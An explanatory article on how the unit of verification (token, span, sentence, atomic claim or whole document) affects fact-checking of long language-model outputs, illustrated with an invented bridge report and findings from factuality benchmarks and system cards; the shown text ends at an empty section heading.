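# Choosing the unit of verification for checking long model outputs

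## What is chosen when a long output is checked in pieces

The unit of verification is the piece of a text that receives a single verdict when somebody checks the text for errors. It may be a word, a sentence, a small factual claim, a step of reasoning or the whole document. The verifier is the person or model that gives the verdict, and the evidence is what the verifier compares the unit with, such as a source document, search results or the earlier steps of a proof.

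A short answer, such as the name of Australia's capital, can be marked right or wrong as a whole. But language models now write reports with dozens or hundreds of facts, and a single verdict fits poorly when ninety-eight statements are true and two are false. Calling such a report wrong is fair to a reader who relies on one of the false statements, but it does little to help an editor find them. Most checking procedures therefore divide the text into pieces first. Where they divide it affects which errors they can catch, how precisely they can locate an error, how much work the check takes, and even the error rate they report.

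### A bridge report

The following example is invented. A source record contains these facts: a bridge closed to lorries in January 2024 after a collision; an inspection in March found two cracks in the north girder, one of them rated urgent; a repair cost £2 million; the bridge reopened fully in June. A model reads the record and writes:

> The Harlow bridge was inspected in March 2024. Two cracks were found in the north girder. It was closed to lorries. It reopened in June after a repair that cost £2 million.

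Every sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that the inspection led to the closure, when the collision had already kept lorries off the bridge for two months. They also would not learn that one of the cracks was rated urgent. The misleading order is a cross-claim error (a falsehood that comes from how true claims are ordered, linked or merged), and the missing rating is an omission.

A variant of the report also contains an ordinary mistake, giving the cost of the repair as £3 million. Checking that variant with four units of verification gives the following results.

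| Unit | Verdicts needed | Wrong units | What the "wrong" verdict points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 32 | 1 (3%) | the figure "£3" |
| Claim | 5 | 1 (20%) | the cost of the repair |
| Sentence | 4 | 1 (25%) | the cost, together with the reopening in June |
| Whole document | 1 | 1 (100%) | something in the report |

A single mistake can make anywhere from 3% to 100% of the units wrong, depending on the unit chosen. The sentence verdict also marks the June reopening as wrong, although it is correct. The word verdict is the most exact, but the verifier can't judge "£3" true or false without reading on to see what cost that much. Of these four units, only the whole document contains more than one sentence, so the verifier can see the misleading order only when checking the whole document, and may still miss it.

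The five claims come from one natural way of splitting the text; a finer split could produce seven. In a proof or a calculation, another possible unit is the reasoning step, which a verifier checks against the steps before it. A procedure can also use more than one unit. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a checker that represents each sentence as a graph of its factual elements. It judges a structurally simple sentence as a whole. If the graph is very spread out or has disconnected parts, which suggests that the sentence contains several independent facts, it judges the elements instead.

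### Split, restore, judge, aggregate

Nearly all published procedures split the text, restore the context that splitting removes, judge each unit against evidence, and combine the verdicts. Many papers count only three stages because they treat restoring context as part of splitting or judging. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three functions. The first turns a response into a set of units, the second gives each unit a score between 0 and 1 based on its evidence, and the third combines these into one score for the response.

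*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the common form of splitting, in which a language model takes one sentence at a time and writes out the claims in it. This is called decomposition, and it usually produces atomic claims, each meant to state a single fact that can be true or false by itself. The last sentence of the bridge report, for example, gives one claim about the reopening and another about the cost. How the output is split largely determines what the procedure can detect, because a connection between two units is not part of either one. Some sentences cannot be usefully split at all. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give the example of a sentence saying that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct and not for political disagreement. Splitting that sentence into small facts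 loses the precedent, which was its main point.

Smaller units also lose more context. "It was closed to lorries", for example, doesn't identify a bridge. One remedy is decontextualization, which means rewriting the claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the text. Song and colleagues do this while splitting the text. Their extractor receives up to three sentences before the current one and up to one after, so that it can replace "it" with "the Harlow bridge". The other remedy is to leave the unit unchanged and give the verifier the context. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, compares a verifier given only the unit with one also given the question and the full answer. The instructions allow the verifier to use the answer to work out what the unit refers to, but not as evidence, since a claim could otherwise be used to support itself.

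The choice of unit also matters when each unit is judged, because in many systems its text doubles as the search query. Song and colleagues send each claim to Google as it stands, and they found that long, complex assertions sometimes fail because the search doesn't bring up the right documents. Bouchard and colleagues use no outside source. They check each unit against other answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. In the simplest of their methods, a unit's score is the probability that an answer implies it, averaged over those answers. This is inexpensive to run, but it measures consistency, so a model that writes "£3 million" every time would get a high score for it even if the figure were wrong.

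A false alarm is a verdict of "wrong" on a unit or document that is correct. The number of false alarms depends partly on how a procedure treats inconclusive evidence. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The annotators marked 176 claims as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. For later experiments, the researchers merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". That choice is defensible, but the error rate is 45% if every unsupported claim counts as wrong and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do. Under the 45% count, any true claims among the 135 inconclusive ones would be false alarms.

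Checking more units takes more time and money. Each unit needs at least one call to the verifier and usually a search. The search-based verifier in *MedSNIP* can go through several rounds per unit, taking up to three passages per query from Google and as many from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, before it returns true, false or "abstain". For SAFE, an earlier checker that rewrites each claim and then tests its relevance, Song and colleagues reported 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, making the calls one after another. The fixed prompt text for those two steps alone cost about $1.70. These figures are from 2024 and would differ with a current model, but a report with 100 claims in 30 sentences still needs 100 checks if the unit is the claim, or 30 if it is the sentence.

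Last, an aggregation rule turns the verdicts on the units into a verdict or score for the whole output. If the rule is to report the share of supported claims, the £3 million variant gets 80%. If the rule is that one wrong claim fails the report, it fails. Neither rule takes any account of length, so a "report" consisting of the single claim that the bridge reopened in June would pass both perfectly. To prevent this, Song and colleagues use a score called F1@K, which combines two quantities:

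- precision P, the share of the output's claims that the evidence supports;
- recall R, the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1.

The score is 2PR / (P + R), and K is the median number of claims in answers to prompts of the same kind. With K set at 5, the £3 million variant has P = 0.8 and R = 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The one-claim report has P = 1 and R = 0.2, so it scores 0.33. The original bridge report scores 1 even though it omits the urgent crack, because this kind of recall counts supported facts whether or not they are the ones a reader needed.

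### From the claim to the document

The rules "share of wrong claims" and "any wrong claim" give the two most quoted error rates, which can differ greatly. The claim-level error rate is the share of an output's claims that are wrong, and the document-level error rate is the share of outputs that contain at least one error.

If each of a report's n claims is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the report is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 100, this is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so a model that gets 98% of claims right produces a flawed report about 87% of the time. With 10 claims per report, about 18% of reports are flawed. For 90% of 100-claim reports to be free of errors, the model would need a claim-level error rate of roughly one in a thousand.

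The same arithmetic applies to the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, again independently, and a report fails if any claim is flagged. Then 87% of flawless 100-claim reports will fail. Checking small units under a strict aggregation rule therefore requires a verifier far more accurate than would seem necessary for judging single claims.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false, though. If a model confuses the Harlow bridge with another bridge, it will get the date, the girder and the cost wrong together. When errors cluster like this, more reports are free of errors at the same claim-level error rate. If half of all reports are on easy subjects and contain no errors, and each claim in the other half is wrong with probability 4%, the average is still 2%, but 51% of 100-claim reports are free of errors instead of 13%. In the extreme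 case, the model gets every claim wrong in 2% of its reports and every claim right in the rest, so the document-level error rate is also 2%.

If each report contains n claims and a fraction p of all claims are wrong, the document-level error rate, meaning the share of reports with at least one wrong claim, can be anywhere from p to n times p (capped at 100%). For 100 claims per report and p = 2%, the range is 2% to 100%, so the claim-level rate alone gives very little idea of how many reports are free of errors.

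Clustering also changes how well a spot check works. A verifier who picks 10 claims at random from a 100-claim report with a single error has a 10% chance of finding it. If the report has 10 errors, the chance of finding at least one is 67%. So when errors cluster, fewer reports contain them, but a spot check is more likely to find one in the reports that do, which helps a verifier who can check only a sample.

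### Both rates in practice

OpenAI has published error rates for its models by claim and by response. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 (the safety and performance document published with the model) includes the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. It shows that for gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses had at least one major wrong claim. The last column below is not in the chart but is calculated from the claim-level rate and the average number of claims, assuming independent errors.

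| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any wrong claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The gap between 4.8% and 29% may come partly from errors clustering, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the response-level figure counts only major errors while the claim-level figure counts all of them. At 4.5%, an average response has about 0.34 wrong claims. If all the wrong claims were in the 4.8% of responses with a major error, each such response would have about seven, which is nearly every claim in a response of average length. That is hard to believe, so many of the wrong claims were probably minor ones in responses that the chart counts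 as clean.

In the two bottom rows, o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when measured by claim but slightly less accurate when measured by response, and it makes more claims per response. The differences are small enough to be noise, but a change of unit can reverse a ranking in this way.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The card attributes this gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Claims can be literally 23% more likely to be correct only if at most 81% were correct before, so OpenAI may mean that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong. In that case, 30% more claims per response would bring the number of errors per response back to where it was. Such a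 model would be a real improvement for someone who looks up single facts, but almost none for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

Absolute error rates can't be reliably compared between system cards. According to the news site Aigazine, a second-hand source, the December 2025 GPT-5.2 card lists major errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for that model, and in 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate is a quarter of its rate in the August chart, but its response-level rate is higher. The prompts, the grading or the model version must have changed in between.

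The choice of unit has kept shifting since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 update, measures both rates using a grading model with web access, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% against GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement to customers, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), uses the response as its unit: on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one error became 68% less common. It also says the new model was tuned to leave out unnecessary detail, but it doesn't separate the effect of fewer errors per claim from that of fewer claims. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed no claim-level rate among its two factuality metrics, which were whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error a user had flagged.

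## Tokens, marked spans and sentences as units

Language models write text in tokens, which are short fragments such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "£3 million", for example, might consist of the tokens "£", "3" and "million". Tokens are the smallest units a verifier could use. The model computes numbers for each token as it writes, so a check that uses those numbers can raise a warning before the sentence ends.

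### What a token's score measures

The simplest score is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) mentions that OpenAI's web interface for GPT-3 could already display these probabilities. A low probability can mean that the model was guessing, but it can also result from having several possible topics or phrasings. After "It reopened in June", the model could go on to the repair or the traffic, write "a repair that cost" or "a repair costing", and then write "£2" or "£3". Only the last choice affects whether the report is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) draws this distinction and proposes a score that ignores uncertainty about topic and wording.

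A high token probability doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Once a model has written "£3", "million" may be close to certain even if the figure is wrong, and a model that has learned the wrong figure will give "£3" itself a high probability. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) also points out that every token can be likely given the ones before it while the claim as a whole is false.

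The other kind of score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations (the internal values it computes for each token). Researchers train the probe on text with labelled errors, so its score reflects how closely a token's activations resemble those of known errors.

An annotator has to decide which tokens to label, and a single token such as "3" is neither true nor false without the words around it. Missing words are even harder to label. Suppose the record states that inspectors did not find cracks in the south girder, but the report reads "Inspectors found cracks in the south girder." The error is the missing "not", so there is no token for it in the report. The annotator could label "found", "cracks in the south girder" or the whole sentence.

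Most researchers therefore label entities (names, dates, places, sums of money, citations) or spans, which are stretches of consecutive words. The errors people mark are usually longer than a token. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 marked spans in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with unsupported passages marked by hand. The spans have a median length of five tokens, and only 10.5% are a single token.

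### Warnings while the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that flags invented entities as they appear. They chose entities over claims because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas extracting a claim means waiting for the sentence to finish and then usually rewriting it.

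For training data, the researchers had models answer prompts that invite long, detailed replies. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, picked out the entities and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted everything except "supported" as invented, much as Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

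The simplest version of the probe computes σ(w·h + b) for each token, where h is the list of activations at a layer near the end of the network, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, so the later part of the training rewards a high score on at least one token without requiring one on "born" as well. A stronger version also trains small add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, inside the model.

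The table gives results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | AUC | Invented entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the written token was) | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy (how evenly the model spread its bets over next tokens) | 0.71 | 30% |
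| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes are clearly better, but most of their warnings would still be false when few entities are invented. The best probe catches 72% of invented entities at a 10% false-alarm rate. In a report with 100 entities, 5 of them invented, it would flag three or four of the invented ones and nine or ten of the real ones, so roughly three warnings in four would be false. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model decline to answer whenever a token scored too high, and found that when this cut errors meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers.

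Better training won't remove the limits that come from the choice of unit. If the report wrongly gave £2 million as the cost of the inspection, the inspection and the sum would both be real, so there would be no invented entity to flag. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and list them as the main gap in their method.

Token scores can also help with text that has no obvious units. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors to score every token in solutions to mathematics problems, and used GPT-5 and o3 to label the test data. They report F1, which combines precision and recall as F1@K does, but here precision is the share of flagged units that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong units that the detector flags. On the Math-500 benchmark, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters reached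 an F1 of 64%, against 55% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in flawless solutions, or about 25 in a 500-token solution, while QwQ-32B flagged almost none.

### Marking the wrong words

When a finished text can be compared with a source, a detector can try to highlight exactly the words that are wrong. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) gives the example of a summary that describes a law as covering employers with "twenty or more" employees, where the source has "four to fifteen". The detector should mark "twenty".

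Their own detector hides one token of the output at a time and searches the source for a token that fits the gap. If nothing fits well, it marks the hidden token as unsupported. In a hand check of 700 words, it missed 12 of the 71 words that had no basis in the source and 32 of the 41 that contradicted the source. It probably misses more contradictions because it never compares the hidden token with the one it finds. When it hides "£3", for example, the "£2" in the bridge record fits the gap very well, so it doesn't mark "£3" as unsupported.

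Detectors often find the right error but mark different words from the human annotators. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets with hand-marked spans into a benchmark of 6,461 texts, including summaries, translations and biographies. GPT-5-mini, prompted to list the unsupported spans, at least partly covered 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. Spans that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short left out an average of 31. GPT-5.4 then sorted the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. This suggests that the labels contain many errors, though the evidence is only one model's classification of another model's misses.

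People disagree about spans too. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 100 long answers and agreed on about 80% of characters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 span-marking competition, kept such disagreement in its labels. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span got a "soft" label if at least one annotator marked it and a "hard" label if more than half did.

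The exact start of an unsupported span is especially hard to find. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on activations to find the first token of each unsupported span, and never got an F1 above 0.35 on any of three models. Such tokens are rare, with 57 among the 11,914 tokens in one test set. A highlighted span can therefore show an editor where to look, but its exact boundaries are unreliable.

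### What changes when the unit is a sentence

Unlike most tokens, a sentence can usually be true or false. A simple program can split a text into sentences, but extracting claims usually takes a language model, which may change the meaning. A verdict on a sentence also applies to the author's own wording.

Checking whole sentences also removes most disagreements over boundaries. Two verifiers may highlight different words in the £3 million sentence and still agree that the sentence is wrong. Rykov and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones and got an F1 of 0.87 by sentence and 0.57 by span.

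Part of that gain is arithmetic. One wrong word makes its whole sentence wrong, so the share of wrong sentences is higher than the share of wrong words, and a flag is more likely to be correct by chance. A detector that flags everything in the £3 million variant gets an F1 of 6% by word and 40% by sentence. Huang and Lane scored the same detectors by span and by sentence, and GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.50 to 0.69. In one of their datasets of short summaries, 91% of the texts contain a marked error, and the best sentence-level score, 0.91, went to a detector that flags nearly everything. A sentence-level F1 therefore means little without the share of sentences that were wrong.

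Sentences still depend on the sentences around them. Rykov and colleagues found that replacing pronouns with the names they stand for improved sentence-level F1 by one to two points on two tests. The larger problem is that one sentence often contains several facts. Some systems, such as ElementCheck, therefore judge either the whole sentence or its parts, depending on the case.

### Sentences against claims

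Bouchard and colleagues, whose consistency scores need no outside source, compared sentences and claims across five models. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra answers per prompt for comparison. Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied the correct labels by checking every unit against the Wikipedia article. These are the results for the biographies, with the AUC of the best scoring method for each unit:

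| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Best AUC, claims | Best AUC, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72% | 46% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 46% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 69% | 41% | 0.79 | 0.72 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the gap in accuracy between the units is still informative. The answers had about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, Gemini-2.5-Flash would have got about 20% of its sentences entirely right. It got 46%, so errors seem to cluster within sentences, although the grader may have overlooked small errors in long sentences.

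The best claim score beat the best sentence score for every model on both datasets. On the science and geography questions, the best AUCs were 0.67 to 0.72 for claims and 0.57 to 0.67 for sentences. But the researchers tested each score against labels for its own unit, and they dropped subjective claims while keeping every sentence. The result shows that errors are easier to predict claim by claim, but not that a reviewer who splits sentences will judge the same document better.

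Of the scoring methods Bouchard and colleagues tried, a simple one that measures how strongly the other answers imply a unit was the best or within 0.01 of the best for claims in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For sentences, no method was consistently ahead. One method had a higher AUC with sentences than with claims in seven of the ten combinations. It turns the unit into a question, puts the question to the model several times and checks whether the answers agree. The researchers explain why sentences did better with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give different answers that are all correct. The original sentence lists all five professions, so the question it produces has one complete answer.

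To score a whole response, the researchers averaged the scores of its units. On the biographies, averaged claim scores correlated at up to 0.74 with the share of correct claims, while averaged sentence scores correlated at no more than 0.57 with the share of correct sentences. Using the lowest unit score instead of the average reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17. This is unsurprising because the target is itself an average, and it is little evidence of which rule is better for someone who rejects a report over a single error. Claim scores can also be used as a filter. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

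Checking claims is more precise than checking sentences but takes more computation. With the simple method, claims needed about 250 comparisons per prompt and sentences about 50. For each model and dataset, this took 2.5 hours for claims and half an hour for sentences on one graphics processor, not counting the time to generate text.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the unit is correct only if the score is calibrated, and a score can rank units well without being calibrated. On Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, one graph-based claim score had an AUC of 0.77, close to the simple method's 0.79, but its average gap between score and actual accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.12 for the simple method. For sentences, the simple method's gap was 0.16. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, also found that models' confidence is poorly calibrated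 for single claims in long answers. Tuning a cut-off on labelled examples is safer than treating the score as a probability. When Bouchard and colleagues reused a cut-off from one dataset on the other, F1 fell by at most 0.05, but reusing it with a different scoring method cut one sentence-level F1 from 0.63 to 0.40.

Verdicts on sentences are also noisier than verdicts on claims. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of the units, it agreed with Gemini-2.5-Flash with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences and 0.78 to 0.84 for claims, probably because a sentence can be partly right. However, the figure for claims leaves out any mistakes made in splitting the text into claims, which a reviewer who works by sentence avoids.

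For a finished report, checking each sentence is a sensible first pass, and a span marker can then point to the "£3" inside a sentence that fails. Token scores are better while the model is still writing and has not yet completed a sentence. Three in four token warnings are likely to be false, so a warning is a reason to look the fact up before deleting anything.

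## Atomic claims: what counts as one claim

A reviewer who wants to check units smaller than a sentence needs a rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Most systems give the language model that does the splitting only a short instruction and a few worked examples. But there is usually more than one reasonable way to split a sentence, and the same text can get a different score depending on which split the model chooses.

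### From summaries to FActScore

In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed judging summaries by their "content units", short pieces of information weighted by how many human-written summaries contain them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied a similar unit, which they called the atomic fact, to text written by language models. Whole sentences were hard to judge because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A verifier must either call such a sentence wrong or use a label like "partly supported", which people apply inconsistently.

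Their procedure had three steps:

1. They asked a model for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and set aside any response in which it declined to answer.
2. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the split.
3. Other annotators looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

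The score of a biography y is

f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of all facts in y),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%, with an average of 35 facts in 8 sentences. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72%. Since the manual work cost $4 per biography, the researchers also built an automatic version, for which they reported an error rate below 2%. Most later checkers have kept the same steps, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, has the same formula.

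The formula assumes three things: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Other kinds of text fit them less well. In advice to vets, for example, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication year, so *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) weights each claim by the harm it could do if false.

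### What makes a claim atomic

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, looked to philosophy for a definition. In lectures from 1918, Bertrand Russell described atomic facts as properties of individuals or relations between them, from which all other facts are composed. Wanner and colleagues combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, an approach in linguistics that treats events as individuals too. It rewrites a sentence as a list of statements that each concern one thing (one-place predicates) or two things (two-place predicates). Take "Two cracks were found in the north girder" from the bridge report. With e for the finding, c for the cracks and g for the girder, it becomes:

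finding(e) ∧ found(e, c) ∧ crack(c) ∧ two(c) ∧ in(c, g) ∧ girder(g) ∧ north(g)

That makes seven statements, and at least one of them, that the girder is a girder, isn't worth checking. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand along these lines and used them as examples in the prompt, rather than having a model write such formulas.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also start from Russell. For their dataset of 500 Chinese answers, they require an atomic claim to have four properties:

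- **Indivisibility:** it cannot be split further without losing meaning.
- **Semantic integrity:** it contains enough information to stay consistent with the original and unambiguous.
- **Verifiability:** it states something worth checking, as opposed to an opinion or common knowledge.
- **Context independence:** a verifier can judge it without the surrounding text.

It is hard to say whether the girder sentence passes. One could split it into "Cracks were found in the north girder" and "There were two cracks". The second claim doesn't identify the cracks, so it depends on context. Adding "in the north girder" fixes that, but it then implies the first claim, so the two overlap. There is therefore a decent case that the original sentence is indivisible.

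Other tests don't settle what counts as atomic. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a claim atomic if it states only one relation between a subject and an object, so it would split a sentence that gives both the date and the place of an organisation's founding. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammar parser that flags a claim as non-atomic only if it contains certain kinds of additional clause. The girder sentence passes that test, and so would "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", because the parser deliberately ignores joined nouns. But *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives that same sentence as an example of a non-atomic claim. Metropolitansky and Larson add that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". They say atomicity "lacks a clear endpoint", and they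 leave it out of their criteria for a good split.

The choice matters because the score depends on the split. Suppose the inspectors actually found three cracks, so "two" is wrong, and the other four claims in the bridge report are correct.

| Split of the girder sentence | Correct claims in the sentence | Score of the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| Two cracks were found in the north girder. | 0 of 1 | 80% |
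| Cracks were found in the north girder. / The number of cracks in the north girder was two. | 1 of 2 | 83% |
| Cracks were found. / The cracks were in the north girder. / There were two cracks. | 2 of 3 | 86% |
| Cracks were found. / Two cracks were found. / Two cracks were found in the north girder. | 1 of 3 | 71% |

All four splits are defensible. Wanner and colleagues found that the original FActScore prompt often produces claims like those in the last split, where each claim repeats the one before and adds a detail. If an early detail is wrong, every later claim that repeats it is wrong too.

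One way to measure atomicity is to take log₂ of the number of facts in a claim. This gives 0 for one fact, 1 for two and 2 for four, so a higher number means a less atomic claim. This measure is useful for tuning a splitter. Tran, Mai and Le describe a 2025 system by Lu and colleagues that learned to adjust atomicity to maximize the verifier's confidence, and the best level depended on the verifier. But someone still has to decide how many facts a claim contains, and the girder sentence has an atomicity of 0 if it states one fact and about 1.6 if it states three.

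### How much the splits differ

Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same biographies, 500 written by each of 12 language models. One prompt came from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. In another, Chen and colleagues tell the model to split as much as possible. The table also shows how many of the resulting claims a language model judged to be supported by the original sentence.

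| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims supported by the original sentence | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 94% | 33.8% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97% | 35.3% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97% | 34.9% |
| Grammar parser, reworded by a model | 33.2 | 86% | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own examples | 43.5 | 96% | 33.0% |

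Wanner and colleagues' own prompt produces more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, but the average score is the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The finer split lowered the scores of the three OpenAI models by three to four points and raised those of the three Alpaca models by one to four. InstructGPT was practically level with the largest Alpaca model under the WiCE prompt (43.2% against 42.8%) but four points behind it under the finer split.

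The worked examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. The FActScore prompt and the one by Chen and colleagues have different instructions but the same examples, and they produced almost the same number of claims. Someone who wants larger or smaller claims should therefore change the examples first.

People and models also split sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits of 277 sentences with those of human annotators. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences; ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 and fewer for 18. The true disagreement is probably larger, because the annotators saw the automatic split and could edit it. Wang and colleagues call the notion of "atomic" subjective. They give the example "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king", which a verifier could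 check as one claim or as two.

Even a model trained on human splits rarely reproduces them exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 350 of their annotated answers. Its claims matched the annotators' word for word with an F1 of 41%, or 66% when claims with nearly the same meaning also counted. A current model would surely do better, but some of the gap exists because an answer can be split well in several ways.

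### Sentences with nothing to check

Before splitting a sentence, a system has to decide whether it contains anything to check. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 2,907 sentences in their dataset into 2,484 facts, 258 opinions, 64 instructions and about 100 others, such as rhetorical questions, and split only the facts.

In FActScore's evaluation, about 16% of the facts in PerplexityAI's biographies were irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published percentages imply that these facts counted against the score just as unsupported ones did. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 72% to about 85%.

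Hypotheticals are harder than opinions because part of the sentence looks like a fact. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a forecast that sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023. Careless splitting can turn the condition into the claim that growth was the same in both years, which the author never said.

VeriScore, the checker by Song and colleagues, does the filtering and splitting in a single prompt. The prompt instructs the model to extract claims that each describe one event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it, and to ignore advice, fiction and opinion. The girder sentence would probably stay whole under this rule. As one would hope, the number of claims varies with the type of text. VeriScore extracted 2.3 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from its stories.

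Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, filters out uncheckable content in a separate stage before it splits sentences into claims. A model reads each sentence with its context and either discards it, keeps it or rewrites it so that only the checkable part remains. Another stage looks for sentences with two possible readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences for each model tested.

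To compare filters, Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. The annotators found a factual claim in 63% of them. VeriScore discarded 98% of the sentences without a factual claim, but also 32% of those with one. SAFE kept nearly all the sentences with a factual claim, but discarded only 6.5% of the others. Claimify kept 94% of the sentences with a factual claim and discarded 88% of the rest, although it had the advantage of being tested by its own developers, one of whom was also an annotator.

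For somebody reviewing a report, VeriScore's mistake of discarding factual sentences is worse than letting opinions through. An opinion causes a false alarm that the reviewer can dismiss in seconds, but a discarded factual sentence is never checked and may not appear in the results. Kartáč and colleagues decided against filtering veterinary answers for this reason.

### Padding a text with trivial claims

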